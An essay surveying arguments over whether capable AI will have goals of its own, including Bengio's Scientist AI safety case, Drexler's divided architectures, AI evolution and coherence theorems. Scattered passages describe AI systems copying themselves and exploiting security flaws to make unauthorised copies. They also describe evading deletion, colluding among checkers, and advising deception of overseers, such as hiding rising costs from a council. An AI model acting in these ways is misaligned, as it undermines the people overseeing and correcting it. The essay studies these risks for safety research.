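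In one sense developers do select whole models, since they keep the ones users like and retire others. Drexler, like the philosopher Maarten Boudry, compares this to breeding domestic animals. He expects it to produce systems that are very good at pleasing people, and this worries him because social media algorithms held people's attention, as their makers wanted, and still caused addiction and polarisation.

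He expressly does not claim that:

- AI systems cannot behave in goal-directed ways. He says they can and do.
- Arguments for instrumental convergence are wrong. He thinks they are correct given their conditions.
- AI development poses no risks. He thinks the risks are serious but lie elsewhere.
- Capable AI is automatically safe. He thinks safety takes deliberate design.

### Dividing up a large project

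Drexler would organise capable AI the way governments and companies already organise large projects, such as protecting a coastal city from floods. His "structured agency architecture" separates planning, choice, execution and assessment.

- For planning, several models draw up alternatives, such as a sea barrier, raised streets or restored marshes, and estimate what each would cost. The plans are only documents, so producing one commits nobody to it.
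- The city council makes the choice, or asks for a revision. Other models help by criticising the plans from different points of view and answering the councillors' questions.
- Separate systems handle execution. One designs the gates, another orders the steel and another schedules the ships. Each can be as clever as its makers like, but it has a fixed budget and limited authority.
- Assessment falls to systems that check the results. If the seabed turns out to be softer than the plan assumed, they report this to the planners, the council and the builders.

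The council holds the goal of keeping the city dry throughout the project, however many years it takes. The system that designs the gates doesn't need a preference about whether the city should have a barrier, and the planning models have no goal that canceling the barrier would thwart. Drexler argues that smarter systems, even superintelligent ones, would improve every part of this arrangement. He says the arrangement reduces risk but doesn't eliminate it.

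Together, the parts may still behave as one agent. The city's arrangement is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test, since it adapts the barrier when the seabed turns out to be soft. This is harmless as long as the council really chooses. But if the plans become too complicated for councillors to judge, and they approve whatever the planning models recommend, those recommendations determine the plan in practice. If the council then lets software approve routine decisions to save time, the arrangement will pursue the barrier largely by itself, although every part is still a tool.

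The division also relies on the parts checking one another. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that even narrow AI systems could collude. Drexler objects to the assumption that all AI systems will inevitably coordinate and rebel, and he is right that this assumption needs an argument. Even without collusion, if the city used copies of one model for planning, execution and assessment, the assessor would tend to miss whatever the planner had missed. The city could reduce this more ordinary problem by using models from different developers.

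### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is more worried than Drexler about how developers train models now. He and his colleagues argue that models may absorb human drives by imitating human text, and that rewarding them for answers people like teaches them to influence people. They propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without trying to change it. Bengio compared it to the laws of physics, which yield predictions without favouring any outcome (*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, 2025).

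According to Bengio and colleagues, an AI needs three things to be a dangerous agent: intelligence, meaning the ability to acquire and use knowledge; affordances, meaning ways to act on the world; and goal-directedness, which they define as preferring some outcomes to others. Their proposed Scientist AI would keep the intelligence. It would have few affordances because it could only give probabilities. To remove goal-directedness, they would train it only to match the evidence, and they would not let it keep any memory between questions.

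The system has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, written as statements about causes and effects. An inference machine takes a question and estimates the probability of an answer by averaging over the theories. A theory gets more weight if it predicts the data well and is simple, and each extra bit needed to write it down halves its weight.

Suppose two theories about a new drug are equally simple and fit the evidence equally well. One implies that the drug is harmless, and the other that it has a 40% chance of damaging the liver. Ordinary training could leave a model confident in either theory. Scientist AI should weigh both equally and estimate a 20% chance of liver damage, so a doctor would know that the question is open.

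Bengio and colleagues expect agents to become more dangerous with more computing power, partly because a stronger system is better at exploiting flaws in the goal people give it. They expect Scientist AI to become safer. For each properly posed question, its training objective has a single best answer, the probability that follows from the data and the starting assumptions. More computing power brings the system closer to that answer, so it has less freedom to choose an answer for the effects it would have. Theories with a hidden agenda would also be at a disadvantage. The agenda would take extra instructions to describe, and ten extra bits would cut a theory's weight by a factor of 1,024. Working out how to pursue the agenda would also use computing power needed for accurate predictions.

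The reasoning is sound for the ideal system, but the guarantee holds only as computing power grows without limit. Extra computing power also cannot make up for missing data. If the data contained no sign of liver damage, even a perfectly trained system could miss it. A more accurate predictor would also be more useful to someone who wanted to build a weapon, so Bengio and colleagues call for separate safeguards and laws.

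### What LawZero has published

Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. It started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). By September 2026 it had also received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

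In July 2026 LawZero released a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough under stated conditions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that their training method is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Their argument relies on two features of the design.

One difference between this predictor and a base model is how its data would be prepared. Verified measurements and proofs go in as facts. A newspaper's claim that a drug is safe goes in as the fact that the newspaper said so on a certain date, and the predictor has to estimate whether the drug really is safe. A base model given a villain's speech would continue it, but this predictor would treat the speech as something to explain.

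The other feature is that training never rewards the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. A predictor rewarded whenever its forecasts came true might learn to cause the events it predicted. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates this danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose, and then throws the game. Scientist AI would train on a fixed set of data that its answers cannot change.

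The predictor also checks its own answers for potential harm before the surrounding software releases them. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, then a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. That risk is far too high, so the software gives no prediction.

The central theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would add more than an acceptable amount of risk even with this check in place:

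chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

- R is the share of dangerous predictors before training. To calculate it, the researchers group all possible predictors by how large their errors are overall, and take the group with the highest share.
- C is the most by which training could multiply the share of dangerous predictors in any group.

If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000.

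Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine using the predictor to check a mental-health chatbot's messages. To severely harm 100 users, the predictor might have to approve 100 dangerous messages for each, or 10,000 in all. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 occurring would be 1 in 10^20,000. They argue that C is small because training contains no signal about which predictors cause harm, so training could favour the dangerous ones only by accident.

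However, errors are seldom independent. A predictor that fails to recognise one kind of manipulation might approve all 10,000 messages for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues call their figure illustrative and note that the theorem does not assume independence. But without independence, the example does little to show how small R is, and they concede that nobody can calculate R or C in practice. Testers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none would not prove that R is small. The theorem follows from its assumptions in a few lines of algebra, so the strength of the safety case depends on how good the reasons are for thinking that R and C are small.

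Much of the system also remains to be designed. The safety case specifies what the data preparation must achieve but gives no finished method, and it leaves experimental tests of its assumptions to future work. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page featured one experiment on existing language models. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models identified the sentence easily, often without a single mistake. This may help show whether a model could notice that it is being trained, but it does not test Scientist AI.

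For the short term, the 2025 paper proposed adapting an existing language model to check the actions of other AI systems. This would be quicker than building the full design, but the model would still imitate humans, which the full design is meant to avoid.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

Bengio and colleagues concede that people could turn Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident. Someone would only have to ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answer, and include the result in the next question. The software around Codex runs much the same loop. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the paper draws too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. A model that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player once somebody treats its outputs as moves, although nothing inside it has changed.

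The reader's example supports the view that intelligence does not require goals. If the same model can either judge chess moves or play them, its skill does not depend on wanting to win. The example is a stronger objection to the hope that a system without goals will be safe, because whoever builds the loop that turns the model's predictions into actions supplies the goal, and a better predictor makes the resulting agent more capable.

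The dangerous means that Omohundro and Bostrom described can also appear in a predictor's answers. Suppose the city asks an honest predictor which action would most increase the chance of finishing the barrier by 2035. The correct answer might be to hide the rising costs from the council until it is too late to cancel the project. The predictor could give this answer without having the goal of finishing the barrier. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that asking for plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals even without a reward.

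*AI Safety* (2026) describes LawZero's solution, which is to put any agency into ordinary software around the predictor, where people can inspect it. This software receives the goal, makes a plan and proposes an action, such as installing a patch. The predictor estimates the action's consequences, and other, partly independent controls can back it up. As in Christiano's reply to Soares, people can read and change the goal, which they cannot easily do when it is hidden in a model's weights.

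Checking actions one at a time may not be enough, because acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable risk. If the barrier takes 1,000 steps and each raises the odds of a disaster by half a per cent, every step passes the check. But if these effects multiply, the odds rise about 147-fold, from one in a million to about one in 7,000. The safety case includes this problem and requires anyone deploying the system to control the total risk as well.

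The theorem does not cover agents built on top of the predictor, or several predictors that interact. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as current research. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with Bengio, reports that Bengio has since extended the design and believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. He would need a further argument about the whole system to support this, because an honest predictor can give accurate advice on how to do something harmful.

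### Whether anyone will build it

Drexler argues that the burden of proof falls mainly on his opponents, because they have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous autonomous agent, while he only has to show that some designs and development methods avoid this.

His logic is correct as a reply to the claim that intelligence must bring goals with it, since a single superintelligence without goals of its own would refute that claim. But so far such a system is only a proposal. Human organisations show that dividing up the work is feasible when the planners are about as clever as the people who choose between their plans. They are weaker evidence about what happens when the planners are far cleverer.

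Many of Drexler's opponents also argue that companies will build agents even if safer designs exist, a claim his argument does not address. Gwern's argument from competition is one example. Bengio largely agrees with Gwern on this. He and his colleagues write that rivalry between companies and between countries favours more autonomous AI, and that only global coordination can stop this. They hope governments will find it easier to agree on rules if there is a safer way to get many of the same benefits.

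According to Wiblin, critics fear that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter, because leading systems are improving so fast and cost so much to match. Bengio answers that the new design need not cost more and might even be more capable. Companies could also keep their agents and use Scientist AI only to check the actions those agents propose. But Bengio and colleagues say that the checking system must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. Even in this smaller role, Scientist AI would have to keep up with the most advanced agents.

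## The case that real goals need a body or an evolutionary past

Bengio wants to keep goals out of AI by careful design. Some critics think AI has less of a capacity for goals to begin with, because only living things have goals in the full sense. An animal has a body to feed and protect, and its ancestors survived by doing the same, whereas a language model has neither a body nor ancestors that had to survive.

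### Intelligence and the body

Mitchell's fourth fallacy is the idea that intelligence is all in the brain. On that view, the body only delivers sensations and carries out movements, so a machine without a body could think as well as we do if it had enough computing power and the right software. Mitchell found this assumption in almost all AI research. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed in 1976 that a system for manipulating symbols, such as a digital computer, has everything general intelligence requires. Researchers later replaced symbols with neural networks but kept the assumption. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, thought that understanding documents at a human level would probably take a network on the scale of the brain, and he trusted hardware engineers to provide it.

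Mitchell's case against the assumption draws on research into embodied cognition, the theory that thinking depends on the body. The parts of the brain that handle thought are richly linked to those that handle sensation and movement. Our metaphors suggest that we understand abstract things in physical terms, as when we speak of grasping an idea. She adds that emotions and social biases may help make reasoning possible, though people usually regard them as obstacles to it. Human intelligence seems to be "a strongly integrated system" that includes desires, a sense of self and common sense. She therefore doubts Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips and uses up the Earth's resources to do so. Such a machine would have to outwit everyone while lacking basic human common sense.

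All this evidence comes from humans, so it shows how evolution put our intelligence together but not whether engineers could do it differently. By late 2026, language models without bodies had helped to produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis and had learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the typical person. These results are strong evidence against the claim that such abilities need a body. A defender could reply that the models learned the results of physical experience from people who have bodies. That may be true, but it would mean that a machine can learn those results without having a body itself. Most of the mistakes models still make on *Humanity's First Exam* are in visual perception, roughly where Mitchell's theory would lead us to expect them, but mistakes such as miscounting mugs are much less serious than the failings the theory suggested.

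The models' success is weak evidence on whether goals need a body, since a system can prove a theorem on request without wanting anything. A body gives an animal needs, such as hunger, that recur without anyone's request. But the factory robot that stops work to recharge also has such a need, which engineers deliberately gave it.

Mitchell's argument is also less reassuring than it looks. If desires and a sense of autonomy are inseparable from general intelligence, then any generally intelligent machine would have desires of its own. It might act on them without being instructed to, though it probably wouldn't devote itself to making paperclips.

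### Two meanings of "goal"

The philosopher Maarten Boudry attributes the difference between animals and machines to evolution. In *What Does AI Want?*, he says the word "goal" covers two very different things. An evolved creature has a sense of self, a deep urge to survive, and a bundle of drives that it cannot bargain away and carries into every situation. A digital system has narrow targets that depend on the context and involve no self. He thinks almost all stories about AI taking over mistake the second kind of goal for the first.

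Boudry says the same about deception. A moth with deceptive markings doesn't know what it is doing, but the markings still serve an interest, because fooling predators helps the genes for them spread. A language model that misleads a user gains nothing comparable. Boudry concludes that the model shows only the appearance of deception, just as a chatbot that professes undying love shows only the appearance of romance. He overstates the contrast when he says that a model's future propagation does not depend at all on how well it deceives. Elsewhere he notes that companies retrain models that deceive, so deception does affect which versions survive, by making the deceptive ones less likely to.

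Boudry's two definitions also leave out cases in between. Suppose training left a coding agent with a habit of making every program run faster, even when the user had asked for something else. The agent would have a goal of its own without needing a sense of self or a fear of death. Showing that AI lacks an animal's drives does not rule out such a goal. Boudry adds that a model will sit idle forever if nobody asks it anything. That is true of the model alone, but a few lines of software can query it every minute.

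In *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016), the computer scientist Telmo Menezes went further than Boudry, arguing that a superintelligence designed by people would end up completely inactive. His example is a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles. A program gets 100 points for putting the tiles in order, minus one for every move, so it can score 98 if the shortest solution takes two moves. A superintelligence would score higher by rewriting its scoring rule so that every arrangement is worth infinity, and it would then have no reason to move a tile. Evolution prevents this in living things by weeding out any that lose interest in surviving.

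Whether the program would rewrite the rule depends on its goal. It would if the goal were the largest possible number, but if the goal were to put the tiles in order, it would reject the rewrite because the tiles would still be out of order. Menezes also concluded, oddly, that protecting the scoring rule would make a designed superintelligence more dangerous, because the system would stay active for longer and might start an evolutionary process in the meantime.

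### Is AI already evolving?

Everyone in this debate agrees that natural selection can produce selfish creatures. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that it is already acting on AI. He based his argument on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection.

- Individuals differ. There are many AI systems, and no two are quite alike.
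- Some kinds survive and multiply more than others. Companies copy the systems that succeed and drop the rest.
- Offspring resemble their parents. Each new model takes a great deal from earlier ones.

Hendrycks expects competition to push companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to AI. He argues that the most effective agents "will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints".

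In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich say that AI development does meet Lewontin's conditions. But dog breeding meets them too, and most dogs are gentle, because breeders kill aggressive ones or stop them from reproducing. The conditions do not specify who or what does the selecting, and Boudry and Friederich think the outcome depends on this. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are still fully domesticated, because models such as GPT-5 result from people's decisions about what to develop and release, rather than from earlier models competing in the wild.

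Boudry and Friederich warn that domesticated AI could still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. But they doubt that competition alone makes a technology dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators require it. They concede that AI is harder to regulate. A nuclear reactor can fail in a few ways that engineers understand well, while a general-purpose AI has countless uses and nobody fully understands how it works. But they say breeders worked successfully for thousands of years without knowing about genes, though a new crop sometimes turned out to be poisonous.

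This is a good answer to the claim that Lewontin's three conditions are enough to produce selfishness. The comparison with airlines is weaker. A passenger who picks an unsafe airline risks her own life, but a company that uses a deceptive sales agent may profit while its customers are harmed. Boudry answers that such harm comes from human motives, as it does with addictive cigarettes. He is right about the cause, but this doesn't resolve Hendrycks's worry about what competition rewards.

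Another objection is that a clever AI could work out which traits its developers select against and hide those traits. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would do this only if it were already selfish, so the objection assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. Their reply works if the selfishness is meant to come from natural selection, but not against Soares, who expects unwanted aims to arise as side effects of training. Boudry and Friederich accept that their argument does not rule out such possibilities.

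### The exchange over evolvable AI

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed the question in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in *PNAS*. They distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control copying, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens without human control. Their example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a sealed digital world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, though nobody had designed them. They argue that AI development is gradually moving towards the ecosystem scenario.

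Its main objection to the comparison with dogs is that developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control cows. Farmers selected cows for their milk, and better milk does not help a cow escape. Manipulating others doesn't require superior intelligence, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates the mammals it infects.

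Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess computers now far outplay every grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. This is a poor example, because a chess program can act only on the board. But he is right that being able to escape does not give a system a reason to escape. His opponents are also right that if a system gets such a reason from somewhere else, it is more dangerous the more capable it is.

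The paper and Boudry also differ on how close AI development is to an ecosystem. The paper points to the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves and the more successful versions produce the next generation. Boudry answers that success means passing coding tests that people chose. The paper also notes that anyone can copy and modify a model once its developers publish its weights, so no single breeder is in charge. Boudry replies that thousands of separate breeders also produced our dogs and crops.

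*PNAS* published a short version of Boudry's criticism, followed in July by a response from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that:

- Some experts think AI could cause human society to collapse, so regulators should act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, without waiting for certainty.
- Even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour may miss rare catastrophic failures.
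- Deception gives AI leverage over people, whether it comes from evolution or from training, and could help AI gain the ability to reproduce with variations that its copies inherit.
- AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting and have exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. Evolution did not cause this, but it "allows for a transition to the ecosystem scenario".

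If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a catastrophic failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 (at 95% confidence), or about 1,000 catastrophes in a million uses. Boudry accepts that developers may be able to judge AI only from the outside, but says this was always true of breeding. Breeders could safely make more mistakes, however, because one bad potato plant cannot do much damage.

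Boudry rejects the appeal to precaution because banning a technology also causes harm. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so he and his opponents agree on the most important measure here.

Self-copying is the most important of their four points, because Boudry's test for domestication is who controls reproduction. It still falls short of evolution in the wild, which would also require copies that differ, pass on their differences and keep multiplying outside human control. Nobody has said exactly where domestication ends and wild evolution begins. Rana and Singh (2026) pointed out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need measurable thresholds before they can use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems. Biologists have a similar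 problem with animals. According to Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, none of the many existing definitions reliably separates domestic populations from others.

If AI did start to evolve in the wild, attempts to remove it could make it harder to remove. Suppose there are a million copies of a program, and 100 of them have a trait that lets them evade deletion. A clean-up that deletes 99.9% of the others leaves about 1,000 ordinary copies and the 100 evaders, whose share rises from 0.01% to about 9%. If the survivors multiply equally fast and pass on the trait, an identical second clean-up raises the evaders' share to about 99%. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in the same way. Boudry accepts this reasoning and thinks that some AI will probably go feral one day. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses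 and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI helping to find and remove the rest.

### Three uses of the orthogonality thesis

Boudry thinks two equally intelligent systems could have completely different aims or, as he put it in an earlier essay, "none at all". Bostrom's warning about paperclips also depends on separating intelligence from goals, though it sounds like the opposite view. Bostrom uses the orthogonality thesis to argue that a superintelligence could have almost any final goal, and Drexler uses the same separation to argue that it could have no goal of its own. Mitchell denies that intelligence and goals can be separated.

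*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) suggests a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. Bostrom claims that nearly every point on the graph represents a possible agent. A system with no final goal has no place on the graph, so his thesis leaves open whether such systems are possible. Drexler therefore needs a separate argument that they are, which he bases on how developers train AI. Mitchell suspects that much of the graph is empty, because intelligence develops together with common sense and particular desires.

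Bostrom's claim is the easiest to defend, since it is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people often stretch it into a claim about what is likely, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. Drexler's readers could make the same mistake in the other direction, because the possibility of a superintelligence without goals does not mean that companies will build one. Mitchell has the hardest case to make, because to refute Bostrom she would have to show that no method of building intelligence can separate it from humanlike desires, and research on humans cannot show that.

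### Would a superintelligence question its goals?

Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis but deny that it supports the usual argument for existential risk. That argument combines the thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. They think the two claims are about different kinds of intelligence. The claim about superintelligent AI concerns general intelligence like ours, but greater, while the orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end.

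Müller and Cannon argue that neither general nor instrumental intelligence leads to the paperclip disaster. People can think about their goals and change them, so a machine with general intelligence should be able to give up the goal of making paperclips. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might never deal with anything outside its task. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, plays better than any human but has no information about the world outside the game. They still think that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

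The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) answered in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He imagines an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, and which considers whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. It can compare the two only by how many paperclips each would lead to. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. It might switch for the sake of paperclips if a stronger AI threatened to destroy them all unless it did, and offered to maintain a heap of 10^17 in return.

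This shows that a machine could think hard about its goal and still keep it. However, Häggström assumes that the machine has a single final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine could not realise that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström replied that if it acted on that thought, paperclips had never been its final goal. That makes his conclusion true by definition, and it leaves open whether any real system has a final goal in this sense. Häggström is unsure whether people do. If training gives an AI a loose mixture of aims like ours, thinking about them might well change them.

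Müller and Cannon's description of a machine confined to its game also fits current systems less well than it fitted AlphaGo. The same language model can work on software and discuss the ethics of promises. It can reason about goals, but we cannot infer from this whether the reasoning would change what it does when it runs as an agent.

### Harm without real goals

Bostrom thought his concerns did not depend on whether a superintelligence would have "true intentionality". He was right as far as the people it could harm are concerned. If an agent empties someone's bank account because it is continuing a story about a thief, that person still loses the money. Boudry concedes much of this. He calls even the appearance of deception worrying, and he notes that a virus can wreak havoc without wanting to kill anyone.

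The distinction matters more for predicting what a system will do next. Boudry agrees with Séb Krier of Google that a model often misbehaves because researchers have placed it in a story about a rogue AI, and it continues the story. In that case, the misbehaviour should stop when the prompt no longer suggests such a story. If the model instead carries an aim from task to task, the aim should also show up in dull office work, even when nothing in the prompt suggests it. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, told Krier that people inside the leading companies talk about AI motivations because doing so is "useful and predictive". Dennett would accept that as a reason to say a system has goals, even if it has no body and didn't evolve, but only if the predictions hold when the story changes.

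## Does consistent choice require a single goal?

Another argument for expecting machines to have goals comes from the mathematics of choice and doesn't depend on their having bodies, ancestors or drives. A system with inconsistent preferences can lose things it values and get nothing in return. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others argue that a sufficiently capable system would avoid such losses, so its choices would have to be consistent in a strict sense that writers on AI call coherence. They add that consistent choices fit a single utility function, which would make the system fully goal-directed.

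### The money pump

Suppose an AI agent rents storage for a company and can choose between three providers, A, B and C. It prefers A to B because A is faster, B to C because B is cheaper, and C to A because C is more secure. Each preference looks reasonable on its own. The agent is using A when a broker offers to move its files to C for a fee of $1. It prefers C to A, so it pays. The broker then offers to replace C with B for another $1, and B with A for another $1, and the agent pays both times. After three swaps the agent is back with A and has lost $3, and the broker can repeat the cycle.

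Philosophers call this a money pump. An agent that knew all three offers were coming might refuse the first, so a good argument has to work against agents that plan ahead. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) therefore requires a situation in which an otherwise rational agent pays for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what decisions it would face.

Omohundro brought the idea into discussions of AI. He claimed that a system's choices will maximise expected utility unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it waste resources. Yudkowsky argued in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that many theorems support this view, and that an agent whose choices fit no utility function must be harming its own interests somewhere.

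### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The best known of these theorems comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one entry. The theorem uses four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness. Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
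- Transitivity. If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. The storage agent breaks this rule.
- Independence. If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the other 50% brings the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other probability above zero.
- Continuity. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.

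An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if we can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, we can set the utility of A at 1 and C at 0. To find the utility of B, we offer it gambles between A and C, raising the chance of A until the agent is indifferent between the gamble and having B for certain. If that happens at 60%, B has a utility of 0.6. We can then predict choices we haven't observed, such as the choice between B and a coin toss between A and C. The coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agent will choose B.

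The agent does not have to contain these numbers or calculate with them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, regards the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs and infinitely many lotteries, but ten numbers determine every choice among them. The utility function can also combine several aims, such as a company's profits, its staff and its reputation, rather than one simple aim like making paperclips, as long as the agent trades them off at consistent rates.

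Money pump arguments are supposed to show that any agent that breaks an axiom can be made to give something up and get nothing in return. They are needed because the theorem itself does not address exploitation.

### Any behaviour fits some utility function

In 2018 Shah objected that fitting a utility function to a system's behaviour is no achievement, because any behaviour fits one if outcomes are whole histories that include the system's own actions. For example, a robot whose motors are connected to a random number generator might twitch left, right and right again. We can write a utility function that awards one point for each action the robot took at that moment, and nothing for any other action. The robot's sequence scores 3 and every other sequence scores less, so the robot perfectly maximises this function.

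We can explain the storage agent's choices in the same way. Suppose it values C more than A on Monday, B more than C on Tuesday and A more than B on Wednesday, each time by more than the fee. Then its preferences don't form a cycle, and it gets what it wanted. A money pump reveals an inconsistency only if we have already decided that A on Monday and A on Wednesday are the same outcome.

Shah concluded that we learn nothing about whether a system has a goal by knowing that it maximises some utility function. He thought that even an intelligent system could lack one. It might predict the world accurately and know how to bring about different outcomes, yet never act on that knowledge. He agreed that nobody would build such a system, but this follows from what people want to build rather than from the theorem.

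In *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez accepted Shah's reasoning as technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. One plausible connection is simplicity. We cannot write down the twitching robot's utility function until we know every twitch, so the function predicts nothing, much like the desires Dennett jokingly gave his lectern. The goal "win the game" is short, and it predicts a chess program's moves in positions nobody has seen before. A short utility function that predicts a great deal is good evidence of a goal, but the theorem does not guarantee that the function will be short.

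Yudkowsky replied that Shah had missed the point of the argument, which concerns outcomes in the world. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a system for what it achieves, so it penalizes strategies that go round in circles, and natural selection does the same to animals. A system could in theory have an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, but training would remove that preference. He thinks this is why animals mostly behave as if they had ranked their desires.

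This is a good explanation of why capable systems waste little effort. If developers reward a delivery robot for the parcels it delivers on one battery charge, every needless loop reduces the number it delivers, and training will reduce the loops. But the developers made parcels matter when they chose the reward. The mathematics shows only that, if parcels matter, the robot should not drive in circles. Shah does not dispute this version. He worries about goal-directed AI and thinks people are likely to build it, but for reasons such as how they train it rather than because of the mathematics.

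Training for outcomes also doesn't have to produce one set of preferences for all occasions. A language model may negotiate a low price for a buyer in the morning and a high price for a seller in the afternoon. Nobody can use this difference to pump money out of it, because each client has a separate account and both may get a good deal. Its choices need to be consistent within each job, and an assigned goal is enough for that.

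Grace (2021) responds to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* by defending a weaker claim, that coherence arguments describe a pressure towards goals. That seems right for systems that already have some preferences about outcomes. An agent that wants money and notices the broker's trick has a reason to change its behavior. The twitching robot has no such reason, because it loses nothing it wanted.

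### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected to a different part of the argument. In *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023), he examined the theorems cited for it and found that none proves that an agent must either fit a utility function or risk a dominated strategy, as the argument requires. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not mention dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

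Completeness rules out what Thornley calls a preferential gap, in which an agent has no preference between two options but isn't indifferent between them either. This requirement may look harmless because an agent always has to choose something, but an agent can choose an option without preferring it. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once we add a dollar to it. But someone who can't say whether she prefers a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album may still have no preference after we add a dollar to the egg.

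She prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, but has no preference between the album and either of them. No utility function can represent these preferences. The album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with the dollar, but the egg with the dollar must have a higher utility than the egg alone.

She might also lose money. If she starts with A-plus, she may swap it for B and then swap B for A. Neither swap goes against her preferences, yet she ends up a dollar poorer. If she decided on each offer by tossing a coin, this would happen a quarter of the time.

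She can avoid the loss by following a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She turned down A-plus when she swapped it for the album, and the plain egg is worse than A-plus, so she keeps the album. The rule never makes her act against a preference, because she didn't prefer the egg to the album. Thornley argues that the rule protects her against every money pump for completeness, provided that her definite preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices.

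Doody says in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that incomplete preferences are enough to make an agent vulnerable to money pumps. Someone who tosses a coin at each choice is vulnerable, but her preferences don't force her to take the losing path, and she can avoid it by following Thornley's rule. The rule requires memory, so a coding agent whose software condenses its history might forget the dollar it had turned down and then accept the plain egg.

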